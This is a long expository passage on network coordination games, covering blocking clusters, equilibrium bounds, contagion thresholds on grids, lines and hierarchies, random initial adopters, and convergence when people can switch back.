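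When thresholds differ between people, so does the required density. Easley and Kleinberg define a blocking cluster as a group in which each member *i* has more than a share 1 − *q_i* of their neighbours inside. A cascade is complete exactly when the people outside the initial adopters contain no blocking cluster, and both halves of the proof still hold with *q_i* in place of *q*. People with high thresholds need only a small share of their neighbours inside the cluster. Suppose two friends each have ten neighbours, including each other, and a threshold of 0.95. The pair contains 10 per cent of each friend's neighbours, more than the 5 per cent required, so neither will adopt A even if all their other neighbours do.

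### Which equilibria people can reach

The cluster theorem assumes that nobody returns to B. If people may switch either way, the outcome can depend on who reconsiders first. Neary shows how to find the limits of the possible outcomes using two artificial processes, each allowing people to switch in only one direction.

In an upward run, only people who use B and would do better with A switch, one at a time, until no such people are left. The order doesn't affect where the run ends, because each switch to A makes A more attractive to others, so anyone who wants to switch still wants to when their turn comes. Nobody switches twice, so a run with *n* people takes at most *n* switches. A downward run is the same process from A to B. Neary assumes that nobody is ever exactly indifferent.

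From any mixture, a downward run followed by an upward run leads to an equilibrium, which we call the low end. After the downward run, no remaining user of A wants to switch. The upward run only adds users of A, so the existing users still don't want to switch, and neither do the new ones. When it ends, no user of B wants to switch either. An upward run followed by a downward run also leads to an equilibrium, the high end, which may be the same one. Everyone who uses A at the low end also uses A at the high end.

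Neary proves that these two states bound every equilibrium that people can reach by switching one at a time, in any order and in either direction. Each person who still uses A after the downward run has more than a share *q* of their neighbours in that same group. These people never give up A, whatever everyone else does, so they use A in every equilibrium the process reaches. So does everyone whom an upward run from that group would convert, since otherwise somebody would still want to switch. Together, these are all the users of A in the lower state. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives the upper bound.

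Neary's example has six people. Persons 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5 form a line in that order, and person 3 is linked only to person 2. The threshold is 0.6, as it would be with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. There are four equilibria. Suppose persons 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with A and persons 1 and 3 with B.

| Users of A in the equilibrium | Reachable from this start? | One order of switches |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | yes | 6, 2, 4 and 5 switch to B |
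| 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | 3 switches to A, then 6 to B |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | no | none |
| everyone | yes | 1 and 3 switch to A |

A downward run from this start ends with everyone using B, and an upward run ends with everyone using A. The bounds are therefore as wide as possible, and all four equilibria lie between them, but one cannot be reached from this start. Reaching it would require person 4 to switch to B, which can happen only after person 2 has switched to B. Person 2 switches only when persons 3 and 6 are both using B. After that, 3 and 6 have no reason to choose A while 2 uses B, and 2 has no reason to return to A while they use B. Person 2 therefore never returns to A, but the equilibrium requires person 2 to use A.

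If person 1 moves first, everybody ends with A, whatever order the others move in. If person 6 moves first, the high end falls from everyone to persons 2, 3, 4 and 5. Neary proves that the two ends can only move closer together as people revise, even if several switch at once. The ends eventually settle, even when simultaneous switching makes people alternate forever.

One equilibrium is above another if everyone who uses A in the lower one also uses it in the upper one. Some pairs have no such order, like the two middle rows of the table. Economists already knew that the equilibria form a lattice, meaning that any two have a lowest equilibrium above both and a highest one below both. Neary shows how to find these using runs. An upward run that starts with A for everyone who uses it in either equilibrium ends at the one above. A downward run that starts with A only for those who use it in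 both ends at the one below. For the two middle rows, only persons 2 and 3 use A in both, so the downward run starts with them. Person 2 then has just one of three neighbours using A and switches to B, person 3 follows, and everyone ends up using B.

### How many equilibria there are

The number of equilibria depends strongly on both the network and the thresholds. Adam and colleagues compare two rings of *n* people, in which everyone has two neighbours. If each person uses A whenever at least one neighbour does, the only two equilibria are everyone using A and everyone using B, because any user of B next to a user of A will switch.

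Now suppose every third person on the ring needs both neighbours to use A, while the rest still need only one. Those who need one come in adjacent pairs, separated by single people who need two. A pair that uses A keeps using it, since each member needs only the other. A pair that uses B also keeps using it, because the people on either side need both neighbours to use A and so use B themselves. Each of the *n*/3 pairs can use A or B independently, so there are at least 2^(*n*/3) equilibria, or 1,024 on a ring of 30 people.

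A network can have many equilibria even when everyone has the same threshold. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, study a row of hubs, each linked to the next hub and to several dependants, who have no other neighbour and so always copy their hub. If the two end hubs have four dependants each and the others have three, every hub has five neighbours, at most two of which are hubs. For any common threshold between 2/5 and 3/5, a hub's dependants are then enough for it to keep its behaviour whatever the other hubs do, so each hub can settle on either behaviour. Ten hubs and their 32 dependants therefore have 2^10 = 1,024 equilibria. The same 42 people in a plain line have only two, unless the threshold is exactly one half.

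Xia and colleagues also counted equilibria on networks of 30 people with an average of four neighbours each. They found fewer equilibria when two neighbours of the same person were more often neighbours of each other. This is consistent with the cluster theorem, because a network can be full of such triangles without dividing into the separate, close-knit groups that stop a cascade. Their starting network was a ring in which everyone is linked to the two nearest people on each side. A user of B at the edge of a block of A users has half their neighbours using A, which is above all three thresholds tested (0.26, 0.37 and 0.49), so the block grows until everyone uses A.

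Adam and colleagues prove that counting the equilibria of an arbitrary network is #P-complete. A fast method would therefore also solve a very large class of other counting problems, and would imply that P = NP. Their proof starts from a known #P-complete problem, counting the ways to make a logical formula such as "(*x* and *y*) or (*y* and *z*)" true.

They turn the formula into a network in which a group of people represents each variable. In any equilibrium the whole group uses A, meaning "true", or the whole group uses B, meaning "false". Three further people register whether the formula holds. If it does, their behaviour follows from that of the others, and the same is so if every variable is false. In all other cases each of the three can settle on either behaviour, which gives 2³ = 8 equilibria for one setting of the variables. With *k* variables, *s* settings that make the formula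 true and *F* equilibria in total,

*F* = *s* + 8(2^*k* − *s* − 1) + 1.

We could solve this for *s* if we could count the equilibria quickly. The construction still works when everybody has the same threshold of two neighbours using A, so the difficulty comes from the shape of the network and not from differences between people.

Finding where one particular cascade ends is much easier. Higgins and Sabarwal (2021), in *Control and spread of contagion in networks*, give the example of 100 initial adopters in a network of 1,000. Checking the cluster condition directly would mean examining all 2^900 groups that can be formed from the other 900 people, which at a billion groups a second would take more than 10^254 years. Running the cascade takes at most 900 rounds, because at least one person switches in every round but the last. If the initial adopters keep A, the cascade ends in the smallest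 equilibrium that includes them. The cluster check is an obstacle only when applying the condition directly, though Higgins and Sabarwal describe it as one that has stood for more than 20 years. Kempe and colleagues were already simulating cascades on a large network in 2003.

*Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects* (Higgins and Sabarwal, 2023) introduces a method for finding the highest threshold *q* at which a given set of initial adopters converts everybody. When the cascade stalls, you can lower *q* until somebody else switches, continue from there without restarting, and repeat until everyone uses A. The number of groups to check is never larger than the number of people outside the initial adopters. If persons 7 and 8 are the initial adopters in the 17-person network, the highest such threshold is 1/3.

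### How much mismatch is unavoidable

With so many equilibria, people who would all be happy to match may still settle on different behaviours in different places. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, ask how much of this mismatch is unavoidable when people can coordinate only with those near them. In their model the two behaviours are equally good, like two designs of electrical plug. Each person can privately message anyone within *r* links, and then everyone chooses at once.

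Everyone using A would be ideal, but nobody has a reason to expect A rather than B. Hutchcroft and colleagues therefore require strategies that treat the two behaviours alike, so each person ends up with A half the time. People more than 2*r* links apart hear from nobody in common, so their choices are independent. In a large network, some neighbours must end up with different behaviours.

On a ring, people can do well by dividing into stretches of 2*r* + 1. The person in the middle of each stretch tosses a coin to pick one behaviour for the whole stretch and tells the others. Nobody gains by disobeying, because neighbours in the same stretch will obey, and a neighbour across the border is, as far as anyone can tell, equally likely to choose either behaviour. Only one link in 2*r* + 1 crosses a border, and on average half of those join people who choose differently. With *r* = 10, that is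 1 link in 42, or about 2.4 per cent.

The same method works on any network that divides into compact groups with few links between them. Let *c* be the smallest share of links you must cut to divide the network into groups that each have a member within *r* links of everyone else in the group. With a leader in each group, the expected share of mismatched links is *c*/2. Hutchcroft and colleagues call the network amenable if *c* becomes small as *r* grows. On a square grid, *c* is roughly 1/(*r* + 1). Networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links are also amenable, provided nobody has very many neighbours.

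By contrast, in a tree where everyone has three neighbours, a connected group of *s* people has *s* − 1 links inside it and *s* + 2 leading out. However large the groups are, more than a third of all links run between them, so leaders leave at least a sixth of links mismatched. Large random networks look like trees around almost everyone, and are not amenable.

Hutchcroft and colleagues prove a limit on how much any method can improve on leaders. If a method keeps the expected share of mismatched links down to *m*, then cutting at most a share 4√*m* of the links leaves compact groups of the kind that leaders need. So if *c* is the smallest share of links that must be cut to leave such groups, no method can bring the expected share of mismatched links below *c*²/16. This holds even if people follow instructions against their own interest.

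The proof turns any method of choosing behaviour into a method of choosing leaders. Each person's behaviour depends on the independent random choices of the people within *r* links. Hutchcroft and colleagues measure each of those people's influence on that behaviour with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. The shares of influence add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The central step is to show that if two people nearly always behave alike, their influence shares are nearly the same. Each person then picks a leader at random according to these shares, with the random draws arranged so that people with similar shares usually pick the same leader. Those who pick the same leader form a group. Since neighbours mostly behave alike, they mostly pick the same leader, and few links run between groups.

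The limits *c*/2 and *c*²/16 can be far apart. On the branching network, where *c* is about a third, leaders leave about 17 per cent of links mismatched, while the theorem only guarantees at least about 0.7 per cent. Hutchcroft and colleagues do not settle whether leaders are always best, but they prove that leaders are best on rings. Two people 2*r* + 1 links apart choose independently, so they differ half the time, and whenever they differ, at least one link between them must be mismatched. The expected number of mismatches on that stretch is therefore at least 1/2, which is what leaders achieve.

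The leader method requires people to agree beforehand on the groups and their leaders. Hutchcroft and colleagues show that on amenable networks that look the same from every position, people can form the groups themselves through messages over a distance of 4*r*, though with somewhat more mismatch. If leaders cannot send private messages, a person with most of their neighbours in the next group would overhear its leader and follow that leader instead. Expelling such people until every member of a group has at least half their neighbours inside it solves this problem and makes the group a cluster of density 1/2. Each expulsion reduces the number of links leaving the group by at least one, so the process soon ends. The upper bound on mismatch rises by a factor of at most the largest number of neighbours anyone has.

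The lower limit also applies when people send no messages and only respond to their neighbours round after round. If everyone chooses their first behaviour by coin toss, a person's behaviour after *t* rounds depends only on the tosses of people within *t* links. On a large enough branching network, no fixed number of rounds of majority rule can bring the share of mismatched links close to zero.

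## Proofs for infinite networks: how far a behaviour can spread from a few people

The cluster theorem settles whether particular initial adopters will convert a particular network. Another question is whether a network has any small group that could convert everyone. In a finite network, the answer depends on what counts as small. For example, if 999 people out of 1,000 start with A, the last one will follow at almost any threshold. Morris avoids this problem by using an infinite network, in which each person has at most some fixed number *M* of neighbours, and counting any finite group as small. He chose an infinite population for convenience, and expects similar but less simple results for large finite ones.

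The contagion threshold of a network is the largest *q* at which some finite group of adopters can convert everybody. The better A is relative to B, the lower *q* is, so a high contagion threshold means that even a slightly better behaviour can spread. The definition requires only one such group to exist, so a typical group of the same size may convert nobody else.

Morris lets the initial adopters revise along with everyone else, so they can go back to B. Suppose people are on an endless line, each with two neighbours, and *q* is 0.4. If one person starts with A, both neighbours switch to A in the next period, but the starter, who saw only B, goes back to B. If two adjacent people start with A, each has the other as a neighbour using A, so both keep it, and A spreads by one person in each direction every period.

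The same remedy works on every network. Suppose a finite group would convert everyone if its members always kept A. We can run the process until all their neighbours use A too, then restart it from everyone using A at that point and let them all revise freely. Nobody wants to go back to B, because the original members have only A-using neighbours and the others still have the neighbours who made them switch. A therefore spreads exactly as before. The contagion threshold is the same whether or not people can return to B, so in what follows we can assume that initial adopters keep A.

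### Thresholds of particular networks

On the line, a person next to a block of A users has half their neighbours using A. They switch if *q* is at most 1/2 and stay with B if it is higher, so the contagion threshold is 1/2.

Easley and Kleinberg work through a square grid on which everyone has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Suppose *q* = 3/8, so that a person switches to A once three neighbours use it, and nine people forming a three-by-three square start with A. Of the three people just above the square, the middle one touches all three people in the square's top row and switches in the first step. The other two each touch only two people in the square, but the middle one's switch gives them a third neighbour using A, so they switch in the second step. The same happens on the other three sides. The four people diagonally outside the corners each touch one corner of the square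 and one end of each of two new rows, so they switch in the third step. The square is now five by five. The same three steps enlarge each larger square, so A eventually reaches everybody.

If *q* is even slightly above 3/8, a person switches to A only when at least four neighbours use it. Any finite set of initial adopters fits inside a rectangle, and anyone outside the rectangle has at most three neighbours inside it. Nobody outside can therefore be the first to switch, so A never spreads beyond the rectangle. The contagion threshold of this grid is exactly 3/8.

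The contagion threshold is 1/4 on the grid where people have only four neighbours. Anyone outside the same rectangle has at most one neighbour inside, so a behaviour that starts inside cannot spread out if *q* is above 1/4. If *q* is at most 1/4, one adopting neighbour is enough, and everyone is eventually reached. By the same reasoning, the contagion threshold is at least 1/*M* on any connected network where nobody has more than *M* neighbours.

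Morris gives two more networks with low contagion thresholds. In one, people live in regions of *m*, arranged along a line. Each person interacts with everyone else in their own region and with one person in each of the two adjacent regions, which makes *m* + 1 neighbours. When everyone in one region uses A and everyone in the next uses B, each person in the second region has one neighbour using A. They therefore keep using B if *q* is above 1/(*m* + 1), which is the contagion threshold. In the other network, a hierarchy, everyone has *m* subordinates and, except at the top, one superior. Someone whose superior uses A but whose subordinates do not has one of *m* + 1 neighbours using A, so the threshold is also 1/(*m* + 1).

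Networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours can have different thresholds. Regions of three give everyone four neighbours and a threshold of 1/4, the same as the four-neighbour grid. If people on a line interact with the two nearest people on each side, they also have four neighbours, but the threshold is 1/2. *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* (2019) gives "thick lines" as a family that attains 1/2. In a thick line, groups of equal size stand in a row, and everyone interacts with all members of the two adjacent groups but with nobody in their own. The regions have a low threshold because most of their links run inside each region, which helps its members keep matching each other on B.

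Nor does a grid with more dimensions always have a lower threshold. With nearest neighbours only, the threshold on an *m*-dimensional grid is 1/(2*m*), which falls towards zero. Adding the diagonal neighbours gives 3/8 in two dimensions and 9/26 in three, and the value never drops below 1/3. If people on a two-dimensional grid interact with everyone up to *n* places away in each direction, the threshold is

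*n*(2*n* + 1) / ((2*n* + 1)² − 1),

which is 3/8 for *n* = 1, 5/12 for *n* = 2 and 7/16 for *n* = 3, and approaches 1/2 as *n* grows.

### Two ways to find the threshold

Morris gives two general methods for finding these values. The first uses clusters, which he calls cohesive groups. The contagion threshold is the smallest *p* such that, whichever finite group you remove from the network, the people left contain an infinite group whose members each have at least a share 1 − *p* of their neighbours inside it.

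An infinite group of this kind blocks A at every *q* above *p*, as in the cluster theorem. The group has to be infinite because any finite set of holdouts could be added to the initial adopters, and the enlarged group would still be finite. On the eight-neighbour grid, the blocking group is everyone beyond a straight line far from the initial adopters. Someone on its edge has five of eight neighbours inside, so the group blocks A whenever *q* is above 3/8. Morris also describes families of four in which everyone knows the other three and one outsider, so three quarters of each person's links stay in the family. The initial adopters belong to only finitely many families, which leaves infinitely many others, so A cannot reach everyone if *q* is above 1/4.

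The second method is to number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on. The contagion threshold is the largest *p* for which some numbering ensures that, from some number onwards, at least a share *p* of each person's neighbours have lower numbers. If everyone before that point starts with A, the next person has enough neighbours using A to switch, then the one after, and so on through the whole network. Conversely, if a finite group converts everybody, numbering people in the order they switched gives such a numbering.

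On the line, if we list people in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …, everyone after the first person has exactly one of their two neighbours earlier in the list. In the hierarchy, if we list people level by level from the top, everyone below the top has one neighbour earlier in the list, their superior.

For the grids with larger neighbourhoods, Morris numbers people by their straight-line distance from a centre. A line through a distant person, at right angles to the direction of the centre, contains at most 2*n* of that person's neighbours, and the rest divide equally between its two sides. If the person is far enough out, all the neighbours on the near side are closer to the centre than that person and so have lower numbers. They make up at least *n*(2*n* + 1) of the (2*n* + 1)² − 1 neighbours, which gives the formula above. The threshold can be no higher, because a distant half of the grid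 is a cluster that would block the behaviour.

Both methods require checking every person in the network, and *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* raises this as an objection to Morris's conditions. Checking each node is easy on a regular network but impractical on an irregular one, unless its links follow a statistical rule.

### Why no network exceeds one half

Morris proves that no network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Easley and Kleinberg's version of the proof counts the links between users of A and users of B. Suppose *q* is above 1/2 and a finite group starts with A. Each member has finitely many neighbours, so there are finitely many A–B links at the start. We can let people switch one at a time without changing who ends up with A.

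When someone switches from B to A, their links to users of A stop being A–B links, and their links to users of B become A–B links. Anyone who switches has more neighbours using A than B, so each switch lowers the number of A–B links by at least one. That number can't fall below zero, so only finitely many people ever switch, and in an infinite network infinitely many people keep using B.

The argument also limits how far A can spread. If *K* people start with A and nobody has more than *M* neighbours, there are at most *MK* links between A and B at the start, and so at most *MK* further switches. In the earlier example with *a* = 5 and *b* = 7, the threshold is 7/12, so if ten people start with A and nobody has more than 20 neighbours, at most 210 people will ever use it. There is no such limit at *q* = 1/2, because each switch on the line removes one A–B link and creates another, so the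 process can go on for ever.

### Better behaviours that cannot spread

In the basic game, the bound means that an inferior behaviour can never take over an infinite network from a finite start. A better behaviour may also fail. A can take over from a finite group only if *q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) is at most the contagion threshold *ξ*, or equivalently if *a*/*b* ≥ (1 − *ξ*)/*ξ*.

| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold | *a* must be at least |
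|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | *b* |
| Grid, no diagonals | 4 | 1/4 | 3*b* |
| Grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | 1.67*b* |
| Grid, up to two places away | 24 | 5/12 | 1.4*b* |
| Grid, up to three places away | 48 | 7/16 | 1.29*b* |
| Regions of *m* people in a row | *m* + 1 | 1/(*m* + 1) | *mb* |
| Hierarchy with *m* subordinates | *m* + 1 | 1/(*m* + 1) | *mb* |

On the grid with diagonals, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 give a threshold *q* of 2/5, which lies between 3/8 and 1/2. Each person would earn 24 if everyone used A and 16 if everyone used B, but no finite group of adopters can spread A to everyone.

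In the 4-and-3 game, B is risk-dominant and can take over, although everyone is better off with A. Suppose everyone on the eight-neighbour grid uses A, and a three-by-three square switches to B. A person with three neighbours using B earns 24 from B and 20 from A, so B spreads by the same three steps as before, until everyone uses it and earns less than at the start.

### Slow growth and uniformity

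Morris also gives general conditions under which the contagion threshold is close to its maximum. One is slow growth, which means that the number of people within *k* steps of a given person grows less than exponentially in *k*. On the four-neighbour grid this number is 2*k*² + 2*k* + 1, so growth is slow. In the hierarchy, starting from the top, it is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m^k*, which grows exponentially. Growth is slow when your neighbours' neighbours tend to be your neighbours too.

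The other condition is uniformity. Suppose we number the people outwards from some finite group, so that anyone fewer steps away has a lower number. The network is uniform to within *δ* if, far enough out, the share of a person's neighbours with lower numbers than their own differs by at most *δ* between any two people. Morris proves that a network with slow growth and uniformity to within *δ* has a contagion threshold of at least 1/2 − *δ*.

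The proof is easiest when *δ* is zero, so that everyone far out has the same share *α* of lower-numbered neighbours. Suppose *α* is below 1/2. Call the people exactly *k* steps from the starting group layer *k*, and let *L_k* be the number of links between layers *k* − 1 and *k*. A link between two people in the same layer leads to a lower number for one of them and a higher number for the other. If there are *H* such links in layer *k*, its members have *L_k* + *H* links to lower numbers and *L*_(*k*+1) + *H* links to higher ones, so

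(*L_k* + *H*) / (*L*_(*k*+1) + *H*) = *α*/(1 − *α*).

Since the right-hand side is below 1, *L*_(*k*+1) must be at least (1 − *α*)/*α* times *L_k*. If *α* = 2/5, the number of links grows by at least half with each layer, and after ten layers it is more than 57 times as large. Nobody has more than *M* neighbours, so the number of people also grows exponentially, which contradicts the assumption of slow growth. So *α* is at least 1/2, and the numbering method puts the contagion threshold at 1/2. Morris's intuition is that a behaviour that spreads fast at first reaches people who have few links to one another, and so cannot spread much further.

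The hierarchy shows why growth matters. It is perfectly uniform, since everyone below the top has exactly one lower-numbered neighbour, but it grows exponentially and its threshold is only 1/(*m* + 1). Uniformity matters too, as the four-neighbour grid shows. The grid grows slowly, but the people *k* steps from a centre form a diamond. Those along its sides have two of their four neighbours closer to the centre, while the four at its corners have only one. These shares differ by 1/4, so Morris's result guarantees only that the threshold is at least 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is the grid's actual threshold.

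Hutchcroft and colleagues connect slow growth with amenability, which lets neighbours match well when they can communicate only locally. Both ideas require communities with small boundaries, but they are not the same, since the four-neighbour grid is amenable and has a low contagion threshold.

In real acquaintance networks, the number of people within a given number of steps probably does not grow slowly as the steps increase. Morris cites a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which the median distance between two randomly chosen Americans was five steps. Milgram estimated that people had about 500 acquaintances each. If no two people shared an acquaintance, three steps would reach 125 million people, over half the population. If instead all 200 million Americans stood in a circle and each knew the 250 people on either side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps.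 The measured median of five steps is far closer to the first case.

But fast growth need not prevent a behaviour from spreading. In Morris's last example, everyone on a line interacts with the *r* nearest people on each side, and a hierarchy with *m* subordinates each connects the same people over long distances. The number of people within *k* steps now grows exponentially, at rate *m*. Number the people outwards along the line, as before. Everyone far enough out has at least *r* lower-numbered neighbours, out of at most 2*r* + *m* + 1, so the contagion threshold is at least

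*r*/(2*r* + *m* + 1).

With *r* = 100 and *m* = 10 this is 100/211, or about 0.47. Each person's 11 distant links produce nearly all the growth but barely affect the decision to adopt, because they are only about 5 per cent of that person's links. Slow growth is therefore sufficient, given uniformity, but not necessary. The contagion threshold depends on where most of a person's links go, even though the distance between people can depend on a few links of the kind that sociologists call weak ties.

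### Coexistence

A low contagion threshold also makes it easier for both behaviours to survive. Morris proves that for every *q* from *ξ* to 1 − *ξ*, a network with slow growth and contagion threshold *ξ* has an equilibrium in which both behaviours coexist. This range is 1/4 to 3/4 on the four-neighbour grid and 3/8 to 5/8 on the eight-neighbour grid, while on the line it contains only *q* = 1/2. The range always includes 1/2, so if A and B are equally good, coexistence is possible on every network with slow growth.

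The proof needs a finite group whose members all have at least half their neighbours inside it. To find one, we start with everyone within *k* steps of some person. Because growth is slow, we can choose *k* so that the outermost layer is less than 1/(*M* + 1) of the group. We remove that layer, then repeatedly remove anyone with more than half their neighbours outside the remaining group. This is a cascade with a threshold above 1/2, so by the counting argument we remove at most *M* + 1 times the number of people in the layer. Some people therefore remain, and each has at least half their neighbours among them.

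Now suppose *q* lies between *ξ* and 1/2, and this finite group starts with A. Its members will keep it. Because *q* is at least *ξ*, there is an infinite cluster outside the group that is dense enough to keep B. Everyone else starts with B and may switch to A. Once nobody wants to switch, the network is in equilibrium and both behaviours survive. For *q* above 1/2, the same argument works with A and B exchanged.

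On the four-neighbour grid with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, four people in a two-by-two square can use A for ever while everybody else uses B. Each has two of their four neighbours using A, which is more than the required 2/5, while the people next to the square have only one. A finite group of B users surrounded by A, such as a two-by-two square, always has a member with at least half their neighbours using A, and that person will switch. B can therefore survive at this threshold only in an infinite group.

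### Who revises when, and where the adopters start

In Morris's model everyone revises at once, which is unrealistic, but the order of revision can affect the outcome only when *q* equals the contagion threshold. People may revise in any order, alone or together, provided that they switch only to best responses and that nobody ignores for ever a behaviour that has become permanently better for them. If *q* is below the threshold, some finite group converts everyone to A in every such order. If *q* is above it, then for every finite group there are infinitely many people who never adopt A in any such order.

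The assumption that the initial adopters form a finite group matters much more. Suppose instead that each person independently starts with A with probability *ε* > 0. In an infinite network this produces infinitely many adopters, however small *ε* is. If the network looks the same from infinitely many positions, as a line or a grid does, then every finite pattern of adopters occurs somewhere by chance. So if some finite group can convert everyone, a copy of that group will occur among the scattered adopters, and they will convert everyone too.

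They do no better in the regions network. Somewhere, all the members of two adjacent regions start with B. Each member has *m* of their *m* + 1 neighbours in these two regions, so they all keep B for ever if *q* is above 1/(*m* + 1).

On the four-neighbour grid, randomly scattered adopters raise the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2. *Interactive contagion* (Lee and Valentinyi, 1997) distinguishes autonomous contagion, in which a behaviour spreads from a single group, from interactive contagion, in which separate adopters help each other. The published version, *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation* (Lee and Valentinyi, 2000), proves that from a random start, a sufficiently large population on the grid almost surely ends up with the risk-dominant behaviour.

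Let *q* lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so that a person needs two neighbours using A to switch to it, and suppose at first that nobody returns to B. A rectangle full of A users can't grow by itself, because each person just outside it has only one neighbour inside. But if a single scattered adopter is right beside the rectangle, the people next to that adopter along the same side have two neighbours using A. They switch, then the people next to them, and so on along the whole side. The rectangle has then gained a row, which makes two of its sides longer and so more likely to have another adopter beside them.

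If one person in a hundred starts with A, the probability that a side of 1,000 people has no adopter beside it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The probability that a square of that size ever stops growing is less than 1 per cent. A 1,000 by 1,000 square in which everyone happens to start with A is extremely rare, but an infinite grid has one somewhere.

If people can go back to B, a lone adopter of A switches back at once, so the spread of A depends on two-by-two squares of adopters instead. These squares also arise by chance, though more rarely, and the people in them still play A when a growing rectangle reaches them.

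A finite population has to be very large for any of this to happen. Bollobás, Smith and Uzzell (2012), in *Monotone cellular automata in a random environment*, quote a formula due to Alexander Holroyd for the one-way rule in which a person adopts once two of their four neighbours have. On a grid of *n* by *n* people, the share of initial adopters that gives an even chance of converting everyone approaches π²/(18 ln *n*) as *n* grows. Halving this share therefore means squaring *n*, for example from a thousand people on each side to a million.

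Bollobás and colleagues also give a test for one-way rules on grids, which applies to the lock-out on the eight-neighbour grid. The test starts with everyone on one side of a straight line using A. A direction is stable if A does not advance that way across the line. When *q* is between 3/8 and 1/2, a person needs four of eight neighbours using A to adopt it. If the line is horizontal, vertical or exactly diagonal, the people just beyond it have only three such neighbours, so A does not spread to them. At any other angle they have four, so A advances. There are therefore eight stable directions, all isolated. Bollobás and colleagues prove that when the stable directions are isolated like this, randomly scattered adopters convert the entire grid with probability 1, however small *ε* is. So a behaviour can take over from a sparse random start even when no finite group could spread it.

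This also holds if people can return to B. In a four-by-four square without its corners, each of the 12 people has at least four neighbours in the group, so they never give up A. Such groups occur throughout an infinite grid.

However, the takeover can be extremely slow. If *q* is at most 3/8, the time until A reaches a given person grows like a power of 1/*ε*. If *q* is between 3/8 and 1/2, it grows like the exponential of a power of 1/*ε*. So in practice the better behaviour may still fail to take over a network of realistic size. For rules under which stable directions fill whole ranges of angles on every side, *Subcritical U-bootstrap percolation models have non-trivial phase transitions* (2013) proves that adopters must exceed some positive share of the population to convert everyone.

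Scattering the initial adopters helps much less on networks that grow fast. *Bootstrap percolation on infinite trees and non-amenable groups*, by Balogh, Peres and Pete, considers networks in which everyone has 2*k* neighbours and adopts A once *k* of them have, which is majority rule with ties going to A. If the network is non-amenable, the share of initial adopters must again exceed some positive threshold for A to reach everyone.

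Exact values are known for trees. In a hierarchy where each person has two subordinates and *q* = 1/2, anyone below the top switches to A only if at least two of their three neighbours use it. If the initial adopters are scattered, A spreads to everyone only if about half the population or more starts with it. Below that share, there are endless chains of people who all start with B. Everyone inside such a chain has at least two neighbours using B, so they never switch.

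In all these results, everyone has the same threshold. Pęski (2025), in *Random utility coordination games on networks*, draws each person's threshold at random from the same distribution and generalises risk dominance to this case. If people are lined up from the lowest threshold to the highest, *t*(*y*) is the threshold of the person a share *y* of the way along. Pęski's candidate outcome is the share *x* of A users that maximises the integral of *y* − *t*(*y*) from 0 to *x*. If everyone has threshold *q*, the integral is *x*²/2 − *qx*, which is largest at *x* = 1 when *q* is below 1/2 and at *x* = 0 when *q* is above 1/2, so the candidate is the risk-dominant outcome.

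Now suppose half the people have a threshold of 0.2 and half have 0.9. The integral is 0 at *x* = 0, 0.025 at *x* = 1/2 and −0.05 at *x* = 1, so the candidate share of A users is 1/2. Pęski proves that there are networks, including some based on two-dimensional grids, where the share of A users in every equilibrium is as close as one likes to 1/2.

### The same mathematics in games of incomplete information

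Morris took his methods from another part of game theory, the study of what players believe about each other's beliefs. *Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) uses an example with two investors to show that the two subjects share the same mathematics. Investing costs 2, and it returns 3 only if the other person also invests and conditions are favourable. An investor in favourable conditions therefore gains 1 if the other invests and loses 2 otherwise, and should invest only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to invest.

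Conditions are always favourable for the second investor. The first draws a number from 0 to *K* − 1, all equally likely, and conditions are unfavourable for them only if it is 0. The second investor sees either the same number or the one below it, with equal probability (*K* − 1 counts as the number below 0). If the first investor draws 0, they do not invest. If the second sees 0, the first has drawn 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the chance that the first invests is at most one half and the second does not invest either. If the first draws 1, the second has seen 0 or 1, and the same reasoning applies. This continues through all the numbers, so nobody ever invests, even though conditions are favourable for both with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*.

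We can replace each number an investor might see with a separate person, and link two people if their numbers can occur together. This gives a circle of 2*K* people, one of whom never invests. Anyone with a neighbour who does not invest should not invest either, so the refusal spreads around the circle, just as A spreads along a line when *q* is below 1/2.

A cluster of density *p* corresponds to an event that is "common *p*-belief", meaning that everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. Morris points out that the limit of 1/2 on contagion also follows from a theorem he and Atsushi Kajii had proved about such games.

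## Proofs about people who can switch back: cycles, convergence and majority rule

If the initial adopters keep A and everyone else starts with B, nobody who switches to A goes back, even when free to, because nobody ever loses a neighbour who uses A. This argument fails if people start from an arbitrary mixture of A and B. Some users of A may have too few neighbours using it and leave, while some users of B have enough and join, and these moves can undo each other. For example, if people on a ring with an even number of members use A and B alternately, both neighbours of each person use the other behaviour. If everyone revises at once, they all switch, and everyone is still mismatched with both neighbours. This repeats forever at any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and nobody ever earns anything. Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*,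 note that the same happens under majority rule when everyone in a group is linked to everyone else and exactly half use A. Each person has one more neighbour on the other side than on their own, so everyone switches at every step.

### One person at a time

The endless switching stops if people revise one at a time. To prove it, we need a potential, a single number for the whole network that rises with every improving switch. Let *x_i* be 1 if person *i* uses A and 0 if they use B, and define

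*P* = (number of links between two users of A) − (sum of *q_i d_i x_i* over all people).

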